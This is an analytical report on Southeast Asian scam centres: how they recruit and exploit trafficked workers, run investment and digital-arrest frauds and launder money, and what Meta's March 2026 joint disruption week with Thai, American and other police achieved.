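# The March 2026 operation by Meta and police agencies against scam centres in Southeast Asia

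## How scam centres in Southeast Asia work and why they need social media accounts

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced in March that it had disabled more than 150,000 accounts tied to scam centres in Southeast Asia and that Thai police had arrested 21 people. Before the announcement, Meta spent a week in Bangkok working with the Royal Thai Police, the FBI, a US Justice Department task force and police from nine other countries.

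A scam centre is a site where many people, some of them trafficked, carry out online fraud full-time. The best-known kind is a guarded compound. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a study by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), includes accounts from survivors who described walled sites with armed guards, some larger than 500 acres, with supermarkets, restaurants and casinos inside. Smaller operations run from a hotel, a gated house or a single flat. Mishra (2026) reported in *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* that separate units find targets, write scripts and move the money.

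### From casinos to fraud

The scam industry grew out of gambling. China prohibits almost all gambling, and from the 1990s casinos for Chinese customers spread through neighbouring countries, where some governments promoted them as economic development. According to *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), a report by a United States Institute of Peace study group, when the casinos went online, operators hired large marketing teams to befriend possible gamblers on apps such as WeChat and persuade them to open accounts and move money abroad. Some of these marketers exploited their clients' emotional needs. The industry therefore already had staff who were used to persuading strangers through chat apps when it began offering fake investments.

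The centres are best known for cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which a stranger wins the victim's trust online and then persuades them to pay into a fake trading platform. Scammers call it "pig butchering" because they liken building the victim's trust to fattening a pig before slaughter. The first reported cases were in China in 2018.

During the pandemic, China closed its borders and called its travellers home, so the casino enclaves lost their guests and much of their Chinese-speaking staff at once. Operators turned to fraud and began to look for victims and workers all over the world. *Compound crime* (2025), a study by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), also places the build-up of scam centres in the pandemic years.

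The change took a different form in each country. In Cambodia, from late 2020, operators fortified empty casinos and the buildings around them in the coastal city of Sihanoukville, the border towns of Poipet and Bavet, and the capital. In Myanmar, the elected government spent 2020 trying to close the gambling enclaves in Karen State, on the Thai border. The military coup of February 2021 ended that effort, and by mid-2023 there were more than 30 scam enclaves along the Thai border and nearly 100 along the Chinese one. In Laos, the main site is the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone. The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, argues that the low taxes and light regulation such zones offer investors also suit criminal networks.

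The operators can also move. When China acted against the compounds on its border in late 2023, many operators went south to Karen State, or to Cambodia and Laos.

### Who runs and who protects the compounds

Criminal groups of Chinese origin run most of the large compounds, and those who hold power locally protect them. In Myanmar, the protectors are mainly border guard forces, ethnic militias that accepted the army's command under a scheme it began in 2006. In return, the army let them run their own zones and tolerated any illicit business there. In Cambodia, according to the study group, members of the local elite own many of the compounds.

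The most detailed account of such a business comes from an American indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025). It charges the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, with fraud and money-laundering conspiracies. Prosecutors allege that the group built and ran at least ten compounds, and that its executives bribed officials for advance warning of raids. Everything drawn from the indictment here is allegation, but the claim about warnings matches what survivors from other places told OHCHR. They said managers moved them to another building, or made them stop work and hide, before the police arrived. Cambodia later arrested and deported Chen.

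Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese state supports the groups. The think-tank analyst Nathan Picarsic called the scams "state-backed" at a US Senate hearing in January 2026 (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *Made in China, Paid by Seniors*, 2026). The United States Institute of Peace group thought the state had mixed incentives. Crime bosses had presented their projects as part of China's Belt and Road investment programme and had found partners in state-owned firms, but Chinese police also arrested militia leaders in Myanmar over the scams. In September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced 28 people for their part in operations there. The state seems to have tolerated some groups and pursued others, rather than backing them all.

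### How the centres get and keep their workers

Most workers arrive after accepting an offer of a different job. Advertisements may offer jobs in programming, translation, customer service or a restaurant kitchen. Recruiters hold several rounds of interviews, set typing tests and often pay for the flight. Many victims travel to Thailand first. Syndicates there take their identity documents and traffic them to the compounds, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026), a Justice Department announcement.

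Survivors named Facebook most often as the platform where recruiters reached them. The recruiters then usually moved the conversation to Telegram, WhatsApp, Signal or LINE. But most survivors were recruited through someone they trusted. Of the 19 whom OHCHR surveyed, seven knew and trusted the recruiter, and another seven first heard of the job from someone they trusted. Only about a quarter found it by searching social media themselves. The sample is small, but in a separate study of 62 survivors, 79 per cent found the job through acquaintances. Some recruitment involves both social media and a trusted contact. One Thai woman's partner forwarded her a Facebook post about restaurant work, apparently in good faith. Managers also pay or pressure captives to recruit others, and survivors mentioned bonuses of $300 to $2,000 per recruit.

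When workers arrive, the operators take their passports and often their phones, and only then show them a contract. One man from Bangladesh had to sign a contract that committed him to 18 months of work and $200,000 in profit. A Thai survivor had a target of $9,500 a day. People worked 16 hours or more at a stretch. Those who missed their targets were fined, which put them in debt, and then beaten or sold to another compound. All the survivors OHCHR interviewed had suffered or witnessed treatment that it classes as torture. Some families received ransom demands of tens of thousands of dollars, with a video call to show them the abuse.

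Some people came to the compounds knowing that the work was fraud, though most of them did not expect violence or confinement. OHCHR regards anyone whom the operators deceived, coerced or threatened into the work as a trafficked person, and under the international definition the person's consent makes no difference. In practice it is hard to tell who was trafficked, and police who arrest a "scammer" may have arrested a victim.

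### How large the industry is

Nobody has taken a census of the workforce, but the usual estimate is at least 300,000 people, which both the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the New Lines Institute still gave in 2026. That estimate dates from 2023, when OHCHR cited outside sources for at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia whom scam operators might be holding, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. The United States Institute of Peace group added an estimate of 85,000 for Laos. OHCHR's 2026 report cites that group among its sources, so its estimate rests partly on figures OHCHR itself gave in 2023.

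Estimates of the scam centres' revenue depend on the same headcounts. The study group assumed that each worker brings in $350 a day, 365 days a year. That gives about $12.8 billion a year for 100,000 workers in Cambodia and $63.9 billion for 500,000 worldwide, which is the "$64 billion" that later reports repeat. For the Mekong countries, the group's text gives $43.8 billion, but the rows for Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos in its table add up to $39.0 billion. The higher figure may have come from assuming 300,000 workers at $400 a day, which produces exactly $43.8 billion. Changing the assumed daily revenue per worker by $50 moves the Mekong total by more than $5 billion. The estimates therefore indicate only an order of magnitude and are a poor basis for judging whether the industry grew or shrank in a given year. Losses reported by victims are firmer figures, but they leave out victims who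 don't report. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, wherever the scammers were.

### One fraud, step by step

The fraud begins with a message that seems to have been sent to the wrong person. For example, a stranger with an attractive profile picture asks whether "J" is still coming to a meeting in five minutes. The target replies that he is not J, and the stranger keeps chatting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Prince Group instructed staff in internal guidance to use photographs of women who were not "too beautiful", so that the accounts would appear genuine.

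This approach works only if scammers contact many people, which requires many accounts. Prosecutors allege that an associate of Chen's helped to obtain millions of phone numbers and account passwords from an illicit online marketplace in about 2018. Chen also kept documents on two "phone farms", rooms of automatically controlled phones, where 1,250 phones ran 76,000 accounts on one social media platform, or about 61 accounts each. At this stage, the scammers depend on social media companies and on the phone numbers and email addresses needed to register profiles.

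The scammer and the victim then exchange private messages for days, weeks or months, as friends or as a couple, sometimes with video calls that show the scammer in luxurious surroundings. The scammer casually mentions that the luxury comes from clever investing. This stage depends on messaging services, many of which use end-to-end encryption. The company running such a service cannot read the messages, so it has to judge an account by other signs, such as its activity or contacts.

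Scam centres also depend on a steady internet connection. From early 2025 the Thai authorities disrupted electricity, internet and fuel supplies to compounds just across the border. Operators there allegedly switched to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and dozens of its receivers have turned up in compounds around the Myanmar town of Myawaddy. Smugglers also hide satellite equipment for scam operations among ordinary sea cargo, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*.

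The scammer then proposes an investment. In the script that the United States Institute of Peace group describes, the victim first wires money to a real cryptocurrency exchange, such as Coinbase, and converts it into tether, a digital coin whose value follows the dollar. The victim still controls the money at this point. The scammer then has them install a fake trading app and move the coins there, which sends the coins to the scammers in a transfer that nobody can reverse. The app's dashboard shows large profits, and the victim pays in more. The scammers need servers and web hosting to run the platform, and the victim needs an account at a legitimate exchange, which may be the last company able to warn them.

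Some schemes use ordinary bank transfers. Prosecutors describe one in which a network in New York served scammers at a Prince Group compound in Sihanoukville. "Introducers" befriended victims through messaging apps and passed them to "account managers", who had them wire dollars to accounts in the names of local shell companies. The managers also set up trading profiles for the victims and manipulated the profiles to show growing investments.

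The New York case also shows how these scams end. When victims asked to withdraw a small sum, the account managers paid it, which made the platform look trustworthy. To withdraw larger sums, victims first had to pay a transaction fee, a tax or a lawyer's bill. These payments were stolen too, but victims who believed a large balance was waiting had a strong reason to make them. After that, the introducers and account managers stopped answering. Prosecutors allege that between May 2021 and August 2022 this network moved more than $18 million from over 250 victims, or roughly $70,000 each.

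The scammers still have to turn the takings into money they can spend. Cryptocurrency transactions are recorded publicly on the blockchain, so investigators can follow coins from one digital wallet to the next. But they cannot see who owns a wallet until the coins reach an exchange that checks its customers' identity. Launderers therefore split the coins across scores of wallets and then recombine them. To get past the identity checks, they use "money mules" (people who lend their names and accounts) and sometimes face-swapping software. They then exchange the coins for cash or pass them through gambling sites and other businesses. For all this, launderers need bank accounts, exchange accounts and somewhere to meet. One such meeting place, a public Telegram group that the study group linked to a militia-controlled company in Myanmar, had more than 100,000 members in 2024.

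Each company along this chain can stop scammers from using its service. Participants in a 2026 joint operation described in the IRS release included social media, email, satellite internet, hosting and cryptocurrency firms. The case for acting on social media is that it comes at the start of the chain, before the victim has lost anything. But a new profile costs a scammer very little, while one with months of courtship behind it is worth much more. The effect of closing an account therefore probably depends a good deal on when it happens and whether the victim and the scammer have already moved to another app.

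### Digital arrests and false jobs

Other frauds take less patience. AdNews' *Meta and Federal Police in scam crackdown* (2026) describes the digital arrest scam, in which callers pose as police or other officials and use video calls to press the victim into paying an invented fine. This scam relies on fear rather than the affection used in the investment fraud. Meta's analysts reported in March 2026 that scam groups were moving towards this kind of approach, according to Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts*. The groups pick out wealthy people, or people in positions of trust, and impersonate regulators, lawyers or police to obtain money or login details. The scammers still need accounts and a video service, but they may send each victim fewer messages, which leaves a platform less time to notice.

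People can lose their money, their freedom, or both to a fake job offer. One family mortgaged its farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay a recruiter's $3,000 fee, and the son ended up in a scam centre. Meta lists suspicious job offers among the common scams that Messenger's chat warnings cover.

### What the accounts are for

A scam centre uses online accounts for different purposes. Judging by the phone farms, the largest group is the profiles that contact victims. Recruiters use accounts to post jobs and answer applicants. Launderers use accounts on Telegram, Facebook and LINE to find one another and agree terms. Removing a recruiter's account may spare someone from captivity without preventing any investor's losses. Removing a launderer's account does not help a victim who has already paid, unless it helps investigators find the money.

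Meta's announcement covers accounts "involved in or supporting" scam centre networks, which could include all of these, and gives no breakdown. The total also doesn't show how many people ran the accounts. If the Prince Group documents are accurate, two rooms belonging to a single organisation once held about half as many accounts as Meta disabled in March 2026.

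## The police task forces and the first joint week in December 2025

Meta's main partners in the joint weeks in Bangkok were two bodies that took shape only in the autumn of 2025. The Anti-Cyber Scam Center (ACSC) of the Royal Thai Police hosted the weeks, and the Scam Center Strike Force, a group of American prosecutors and investigators, was among the US participants. The ACSC dealt mostly with people in Thailand who had just lost money, while the Strike Force pursued the gangs' leaders and their cryptocurrency.

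### The Thai police centre

Thailand had two prime ministers during its 2025 campaign against scams. Paetongtarn Shinawatra's government cut supplies to the compounds on the Myanmar border, then in June stopped exports to Cambodia of electricity, fuel and other goods that might support scam operations there. Anutin Charnvirakul, who took office later in the year, made fighting scams a "national agenda" and in October chaired the first meeting of a new committee on technology crime.

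Anutin also had political reasons to want quick results. According to *Thailand's Cyber War* (The Nation, 2025), the opposition was preparing a no-confidence debate on the government's handling of scams, and a deputy finance minister had resigned over alleged links to a Cambodian business group.

In August 2025, Police General Thatchai Pitaneelabutr was running a police command centre that worked with foreign partners but had not invited Cambodia, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Skips Cambodia in International Anti-Scam Center Over Trust Issues* (2025). The Nation's *DE Ministry and police announce one-month crackdown on online scam gangs* (2025) reports that in late October the digital ministry and the police were planning another centre, where foreign partners, especially from Asia, could exchange data and coordinate enforcement.

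On 10 November the government announced that the police had set up a central "Anti-Online Scam War Room" (Thailand's Public Relations Department, *Thai PM Reports Over 7,000 Cases Tackled in Anti-Scam Crackdown*). A week later the ACSC was issuing weekly complaint figures (Ngamkham, 2025, *Net tightens on cyber scams*, Bangkok Post). The war room is probably the ACSC under another name, but the police do not seem to have published a founding date or explained whether the ACSC replaced Thatchai's centre.

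Police General Thana Chuwong, a deputy national police chief, directs the ACSC. Lieutenant General Jirabhop Bhuridej, an assistant commissioner-general, helps lead it. Thairath's *7-Day Fraud Cases Surpass 5,000 ACSC Freezes Over 1.2 Million Baht* (2026) still named both officers as the ACSC's leaders in June 2026. Jirabhop is also deputy director of the Police Cyber Task Force, which has 13 divisions for subjects such as data analysis, digital assets, online platforms and border control. Thana also appears to head the task force, though translations of the title vary. If so, the ACSC is probably the task force's operations room rather than a separate force.

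The ACSC brings police, banks and regulators together in a "one-stop service", as *European Affairs Department leads EU Delegation to Thailand representatives* (2026), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it. Staff take a complaint, trace the money, suspend the receiving account and freeze any money left in it. The centre asks other police units to make arrests. In November it asked the Central Investigation Bureau to pursue 12 suspects after scammers tricked a former university dean out of nearly 2 million baht.

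The centre's figures show how hard it is to stop a payment in time. In the week of 16–22 November, victims filed 6,936 complaints and reported losses of 620.4 million baht, according to The Nation's *ACSC saves 5.6 million baht in 11 cases* (2025). The ACSC stopped transfers in 11 cases and saved 5.65 million baht, less than 1 per cent of the reported losses. About 62 per cent of the complaints concerned online sales scams, so much of this work probably had little to do with the long investment frauds the compounds are known for.

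Thairath's *ACSC Center Coordinates with Police to Assist Retired Victim* (2025) describes a case from 8–9 December in which callers posing as excise officials persuaded a retired woman to install a fake pension app and then open her banking app. The war room alerted local police, who reached her and stopped her from going further, but about 1.58 million baht had already left her account.

Before the joint weeks, the Police Cyber Task Force was also trying to catch scams before victims paid. In an interview in The Phuket News' *Cops digitise war against cybercrime* (2025), Jirabhop said that one team watched online platforms for fake articles and ads and asked the companies to take them down. Undercover officers posed as victims to collect evidence. Jirabhop also said that platforms were blocking more fraudulent accounts and sharing user data with investigators. The December week therefore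 built on existing contacts between the police and the platforms.

Foreign agencies that shared information with the Thai police also had to consider the risk of leaks. In October the force arrested one of its deputy superintendents on suspicion of helping to open "mule" accounts for a scam network. More than 100 million baht had passed through the accounts, The Nation reported. The officer denied owning them.

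### The Scam Center Strike Force

Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, launched the Strike Force in November 2025. Its founding members were her office, the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the FBI and the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. The Criminal Division contributed its specialists in computer crime, fraud and money laundering. The Strike Force also works with the State, Treasury and Commerce departments. Karen Seifert, a prosecutor in Pirro's office, directs it.

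The Strike Force relies on powers its members already had. Its prosecutors can charge people who live abroad, and Pirro said her office could also seize foreign property because it is in the capital. Investigators can seize cryptocurrency, websites and equipment, and prosecutors can then ask a court to order forfeiture, which transfers ownership to the government. The Treasury can also impose sanctions, which block a person's or group's assets and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with them.

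The Strike Force needs foreign police to make arrests in Myanmar and Cambodia, because an American charge does not by itself bring a suspect out of either country. It also wants American companies to stop the centres from using their services, and at the launch Pirro appealed to companies for help.

The Justice Department's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud* sets out the first cases:

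- **Cryptocurrency:** The seizure team had taken about $401.7 million from scam schemes and was starting forfeiture proceedings for another $80 million. Much of the larger sum must come from earlier investigations, since Pirro announced it together with the new group.
- **Myanmar:** A team seized websites that the Tai Chang compound had used against Americans. At another compound, it sought warrants to seize satellite internet terminals. The Treasury imposed sanctions the same day on the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group in Myanmar, and on others it linked to the compounds.
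- **Indonesia:** Investigators gave local police information about scam centres in Bali that had targeted more than 150 victims in the United States. Indonesia prosecuted 38 of its own nationals. The suspects had taken directions from people in Cambodia.
- **Thailand:** The Strike Force sent FBI agents to Bangkok to work inside a Royal Thai Police war room on compounds such as KK Park in Myanmar.

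The Bali case was the closest model for the joint weeks, because the Americans supplied information and the local police acted on it. FBI agents were already in Bangkok, so the Strike Force could work the same way with the Thai police.

The Strike Force grew quickly. By November 2026 its partners included postal inspectors, the tax service's criminal investigators and the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force*. The group had by then "restrained" $1.08 billion in cryptocurrency, about 15 per cent of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Restraint stops the holder from moving the coins, but victims get nothing back until the government completes further legal steps. Also in 2026, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with running a scam centre abroad, Fox News reported.

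### The December pilot

The first Joint Disruption Week took place in Bangkok in December 2025. The Nation's *ASCS hits scam networks in Joint Disruption Week crackdown* (2025) reported the results on 19 December. The operation therefore probably coincided with an international conference on online scams that Thailand was due to host in Bangkok on 17 and 18 December. The conference may have made it easier to gather foreign police there, although neither the Thai report nor Meta's statement connects the two events.

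In its March 2026 statement, Meta named the ACSC and four American bodies: the Strike Force, the FBI, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations. It referred to the rest only as "other law enforcement agencies". The Nation, a Thai newspaper, listed the same four American bodies, along with the Australian Federal Police, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Singapore Police Force.

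The two lists are compatible, but the Thai one is fuller. The difference affects how much the programme seems to have grown by March. Meta wrote that a "broader coalition" joined the second week and named nine countries besides Thailand and the United States. If the Thai list is right, Britain, Australia and Singapore had already taken part in December, and only six of the nine were new.

Meta described the work as "intensive live information sharing" but did not detail what each side shared in December. The published results cover accounts, advertisements and suspects.

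Meta removed 59,000 accounts, Pages (public profiles for businesses or organisations) and Groups (forums that users join) in the December pilot. The figure Meta reported for March, more than 150,000, covers only accounts, so comparing the two does not reliably measure growth. The Thai police linked the December removals to money laundering and illegal recruitment, rather than to the profiles that scammers use to court investors. If that description fits most of the 59,000, the pilot mainly disrupted the centres' recruitment and movement of money.

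The Thai police also said that the cooperation had improved detection systems and that these were blocking more than 4,000 scam ads a day. But the police did not give the earlier rate, the countries covered or the number of scam ads that still got through, so the figure does not show how much the pilot helped. Meta left the ads out of its own summary of the December results.

The police identified six key suspects, including labour recruiters connected to major scam centres in Cambodia. The Nation reported that legal proceedings and arrests were starting immediately. Three months later, Meta and Axios mentioned six arrest warrants, presumably for the same people, but no arrests. Neither the Thai police nor Meta appears to have published what happened to the six since then.

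If the brokers were in Cambodia, the Thai police could not arrest them there themselves, so any arrests may have depended on Cambodia. The two countries' police had signed a plan that autumn for joint investigations and a task force with 12 officers from each side. But Thailand had kept Cambodia out of its international centre in August, and neither list of participants in the pilot includes a Cambodian agency.

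The Thai police planned to expand the partnership with Meta in 2026 and to invite other large technology companies.

### The executive order of March 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026) on 6 March 2026. That was the Friday of the second joint week in Bangkok, so the order cannot have prompted that operation. But it made action against scam centres a task for the whole US government, with deadlines.

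Trump gave five cabinet members, including the attorney general and the secretaries of state and the treasury, 60 days to review how the government fought the gangs. Within 120 days, by 4 July, they had to deliver an action plan that named the organisations behind the scam centres and proposed ways to dismantle them. The plan also had to create a unit within the existing National Coordination Center to coordinate the work of federal agencies, and explain how the government would use information and technical skills from private cybersecurity firms.

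The attorney general had to keep prioritising prosecutions of online fraud and pursue the most serious offences that prosecutors could prove. The attorney general also had 90 days to recommend whether and how to set up a programme to compensate victims with money seized from the gangs. The Strike Force's seizures are an obvious source of that money.

Under the order, the secretary of state was to demand that foreign governments act against gangs on their territory. Countries that tolerated the gangs could face cuts in aid, sanctions, visa restrictions and trade penalties, and the United States could expel complicit diplomats. This gave American officials leverage in places where neither they nor the Thai police could make arrests.

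The order provided no new money. It also placed no duties on social media companies, so it did not require Meta to take part in the joint weeks.

The order also did not create the Strike Force, which was already four months old, although officials have linked the two. The department's IRS release of June 2026 describes the Strike Force as a "critical node" in carrying out the order. In *Assistant Attorney General A. Tysen Duva of the Justice Department’s Criminal Division*, Duva, who heads the division, described the Strike Force as part of the National Coordination Center and credited a presidential order for the whole arrangement. If he meant that an order also led to the Strike Force's launch, it must have been an earlier one, perhaps the January 2025 order that provided for the coordination centre.

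In July 2026, the month the action plan was due, Republican members of the House Financial Services Committee still saw a "substantial gap between criminal activity and effective enforcement". They wanted to bring the agencies' separate efforts under a single executive task force and combine more than a dozen federal centres that take fraud complaints.

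## The second joint week in March 2026

Police from eleven countries met Meta's investigators in Bangkok in early March 2026 for the second Joint Disruption Week. The participants reported two main results, more than 150,000 disabled accounts and 21 arrests, but published little about how they achieved them.

### When it happened and who took part

Meta announced the results on Wednesday 11 March and placed the operation in the previous week, which suggests 2–6 March. The Thai police seem to have used a later end date. *Meta shuts over 150k scam profiles* (Ngamkham, 2026) cites an ACSC statement and reports that the week "officially concluded" on 12 March, and The Nation's *FBI and Meta Join Forces with Thai Police to Dismantle Transnational Scam Syndicates* (2026) gives the same date. Perhaps the meetings ended on 6 March and the police declared the operation closed when they issued their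 own statement. The difference doesn't affect the results, since the totals on 12 March matched those Meta had announced the day before.

Meta credited the ACSC, the FBI and the Strike Force with leading the week. Police also came from Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand and Indonesia. With Thailand and the United States, that makes eleven countries. *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), gives the same total. Ngamkham reported agencies from ten countries, probably because the police did not count Thailand, the host. The Nation also reported a ten-nation operation but named only eight of the countries.

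Meta did not name most of the foreign agencies. It identified Britain's National Crime Agency and published statements from officers of the Australian Federal Police, the Singapore Police Force and the Indonesian police. The Indonesian officer directs cybercrime investigations for the Jakarta region. The Australian officer was the force's senior officer in Bangkok.

Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where most of the large compounds are, do not appear among the participants. The police in Bangkok could exchange information about those compounds but had no power to raid them.

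LINE, a messaging app popular in Thailand and Japan, also sent representatives. Meta wrote only that they joined the discussions. The Nation reported that LINE would help plan prevention in the region, while Thairath's *Thailand Joins International Effort to Crack Down on Transnational Scam Networks* (2026) reported that the Thai government described LINE's role as sharing data and supporting investigations. No participant reported that LINE had closed any accounts. Thairath placed the 150,000 accounts on "various platforms", but Meta credited the whole total to its own investigators, so the phrase may mean Meta's different apps.

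LINE had an obvious reason to attend. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published on the same day as the results, describes a network that used fake profiles of Japanese women seeking relationships with men in Japan, then moved the conversations to private channels such as LINE. Meta can still close the original profile after that, but only LINE can close the account the victim is now talking to.

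### Which scams and which victims

AdNews reported that the operation targeted digital arrest scams and fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. According to Meta, groups running digital arrest scams may build websites to support their story and hold video calls with actors in uniform on a set.

These two frauds probably don't describe most of the disabled accounts. In its threat report, Meta estimated what scam-centre accounts were for in 2025:

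- About a third tried to sell something, which suggests goods that never arrive, advance fees or fake remote work.
- About a third posted gambling content.
- About a quarter attempted investment scams.
- Less than a quarter impersonated celebrities, officials or others. Digital arrests would fall into this group.

Some accounts attempted more than one kind of scam. The estimates are also rough, because Meta shuts most scam-centre accounts before they contact anyone. It often cannot tell what the scammers planned and has to infer it from how they set up the profile or from accounts it catches later. Most of the profiles showed only travel, food, fashion or luxury goods, which scammers could use for almost any fraud. If the accounts in the March operation resembled those of 2025, AdNews's description may reflect the police's priorities more than the mix of accounts.

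The scam centres in the operation targeted people in the United States, Britain and countries across Asia and the Pacific, according to Meta's announcement. The threat report's ranking for 2025 puts English speakers in the United States first, followed by users in India. Mandarin speakers in places such as China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore came next, with Japan and South Korea close behind. Meta thinks this reflects both the money to be made in richer markets and the languages the centres' workers speak.

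Most of the countries represented in Bangkok could therefore share information from their own victims. But Meta did not name India or China among the participants. Unless their police passed on information some other way, the operation probably lacked leads from two of the largest groups of targets.

### How police and Meta exchange information

The participants have described parts of the procedure, mostly in a sentence or two. The rest is inference from Meta's work with banks and from American accounts of similar operations.

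The police begin by passing information to Meta, a step the participants have confirmed. Meta wrote that it disabled the accounts based on information from police, and The Star's *Global crackdown targets South-East Asia's criminal scam networks*, an AFP report, adds that the police shared it in real time. It is less clear what the information included. Some of it probably came from complaints, since a victim can often supply the scammer's profile, phone number or email address, as well as the bank account or digital wallet that received the money. Police may also have details from seized phones and earlier cases.

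Meta must then look for these identifiers in its own records. Its March announcement does not mention this step, but police information could hardly lead to an account without it. A phone number from a complaint may match one used to register a Facebook profile or a WhatsApp account. A wallet address is probably less useful, because scammers tend to send it in private messages, which Meta cannot read on WhatsApp.

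From the first account, investigators can look for others that the same people run. Meta has described this step in general terms, saying that it increasingly targets whole networks rather than individual accounts, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. It took the same approach in its later work with Singapore's police, whom it credited with helping its investigators to "identify and dismantle entire ecosystems of scammers", according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026).

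Meta has not explained how it found linked accounts in March. It most likely looked for shared phones, internet connections and patterns of behaviour. If one phone runs about 61 accounts, as in the phone farms described in the Prince Group indictment, a complaint about one account could expose the other 60.

Meta's work with banks is a better documented example of the same method, in which Meta uses an outside lead to find a much larger network. In a programme called the Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE), Meta and financial firms share information about suspected scams. Information from FIRE started the investigation into the fake profiles of Japanese women. Meta's investigators traced that operation mainly to seven countries, including China, Myanmar and Colombia, and removed more than 15,000 profiles and other items. In another case, information from FIRE led Meta to remove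 more than 3,000 accounts, Pages and other items that scammers ran mainly from Nigeria and the United States.

Meta has reported the next step, disabling the accounts, more clearly than the others. It appears to do this under its own rules rather than a court order. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry ‘Disruption Week’* describes the companies' action in a later joint week as voluntary. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Announces Seizure of Fake Cryptocurrency Investment Domain* uses the same word for the action of technology companies that disabled scammers' accounts when the Strike Force seized a website of the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar.

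Meta applies two policies to scam centres, one against fraud and one against dangerous organisations. The second covers who is behind an account as well as what they post, so it probably gives Meta grounds to remove a scam centre's profile before it has been used to deceive anyone.

Meta also shared platform data with the police about suspicious activity linked to scam networks, Axios reported. According to VOI's *Disable 10 Million Fraud Accounts by 2025, Meta Strengthens Partnership with the National Police*, an Indonesian report, information from Meta contributed to the 21 arrests. Neither report specifies what data Meta provided. The most useful leads would be the phone numbers behind an account, the places from which someone logged in and the other accounts on the same device. The participants also did not specify which legal rules governed the exchange, which matters because such records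 are private and officers from eleven legal systems took part.

The partners met in person so that they could piece together what each of them knew. Meta wrote that the partners' insights helped them connect separate pieces of information, but it gave no example. A made-up case shows how this could work. A woman in Manchester and a man in Singapore each report a different profile, and their police forces have no reason to link the two complaints. Meta can see that both profiles are run from the same phone. A third account on that phone offers restaurant jobs to Thais, and its owner logs in from Bangkok. The Thai police now have a possible suspect in Bangkok, although neither victim was Thai.

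Working side by side may also help Meta and the police time their actions. A recruiter whose account stops working may guess that the police are close. Officers might therefore want Meta to leave the account open until they have made an arrest, even though the recruiter could use it to reach more people. The participants have not said how they handled such conflicts.

Meta can continue to work on a network after the first removals. When it disabled about 63,000 accounts linked to fake rental listings in 2025, it also set up automated systems to catch similar accounts. If Meta did the same after the March week, the published total would not include any accounts those systems caught later.

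### What the figure of 150,000 covers

The 150,000 accounts that Meta disabled in March were a small addition to its routine removals. In 2025 it removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres, or about 30,000 a day, so 150,000 is about five days of removals at that rate.

Despite this comparison, the week could still have been useful, since the accounts may have been harder to find. Police information is most useful when it exposes accounts that Meta's software has missed, especially those already in contact with victims. It adds much less if the software would have caught the same accounts a few days later. Meta has not published how many of the accounts it had already flagged, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

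The number of scam groups behind the accounts is also unknown. The fake rental network alone had 63,000 accounts, equal to about two-fifths of the March total. The 150,000 accounts could therefore belong to a few large groups or to hundreds of small ones.

Meta did not break the total down by country or app either. A breakdown by country would show whether the operation reached the places where the industry was most active. Meta identified southern Cambodia as the focus of scam-centre activity in 2026 in its threat report, but did not link the March accounts to any area. A breakdown by app would give some idea of how many accounts scammers used for private conversations with victims.

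Meta also did not estimate how many victims the accounts had reached. Many may have reached none. An account reported to the police in a complaint had reached someone, but the accounts Meta linked to it may have been spares. The number of people the operation protected therefore cannot be calculated from the 150,000 accounts.

Figures on errors and appeals are missing as well. The search for linked accounts carries the greatest risk of mistakes, because an innocent person may share a phone or an internet connection with a scammer. Scammers also buy and hijack accounts, as Meta's threat report explains, so some of the disabled profiles may have belonged to people who had lost control of them. A trafficked worker who opened a personal profile inside a compound might also be mistaken for part of the network and lose a way to call for help. Outsiders cannot judge how often such mistakes happened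 without knowing how many owners appealed and how many accounts Meta restored.

### Who the police arrested

Meta wrote that the ACSC arrested the 21 people for "involvement in scam activity", and The Nation called them "key suspects". Neither the police nor the government appears to have published their names, nationalities or charges, or said whether any of them went to court.

The best evidence about the 21 arrests comes from Lalida Pertwivatana, a deputy government spokesperson. According to Thairath, Lalida announced on 14 March that further investigation had uncovered a suspect network that had deceived more than 300 Thais into working at scam centres near the border. If members of that network were among the 21, as the announcement implies, at least some of the arrests concerned recruitment rather than the frauds themselves. That would fit the December pilot, whose six suspects included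 labour recruiters. Recruiters are also easier for the Thai police to arrest, since they often work in Thailand while the managers of the compounds are across the border.

The Nation wrote in its headline material that the operation had rescued the 300, but its article reported only that police had identified more than 300 Thais whom traffickers had sent into forced labour. The article's version is more likely to be right. Lalida, who was presenting the operation as a government success, mentioned no rescue. A rescue of that size would also have required a raid or a negotiated release at the centres, and none of the participants reported one. Identifying the victims doesn't show that any of them came home, but it does allow police to warn their families and look for the same recruiters in other cases.

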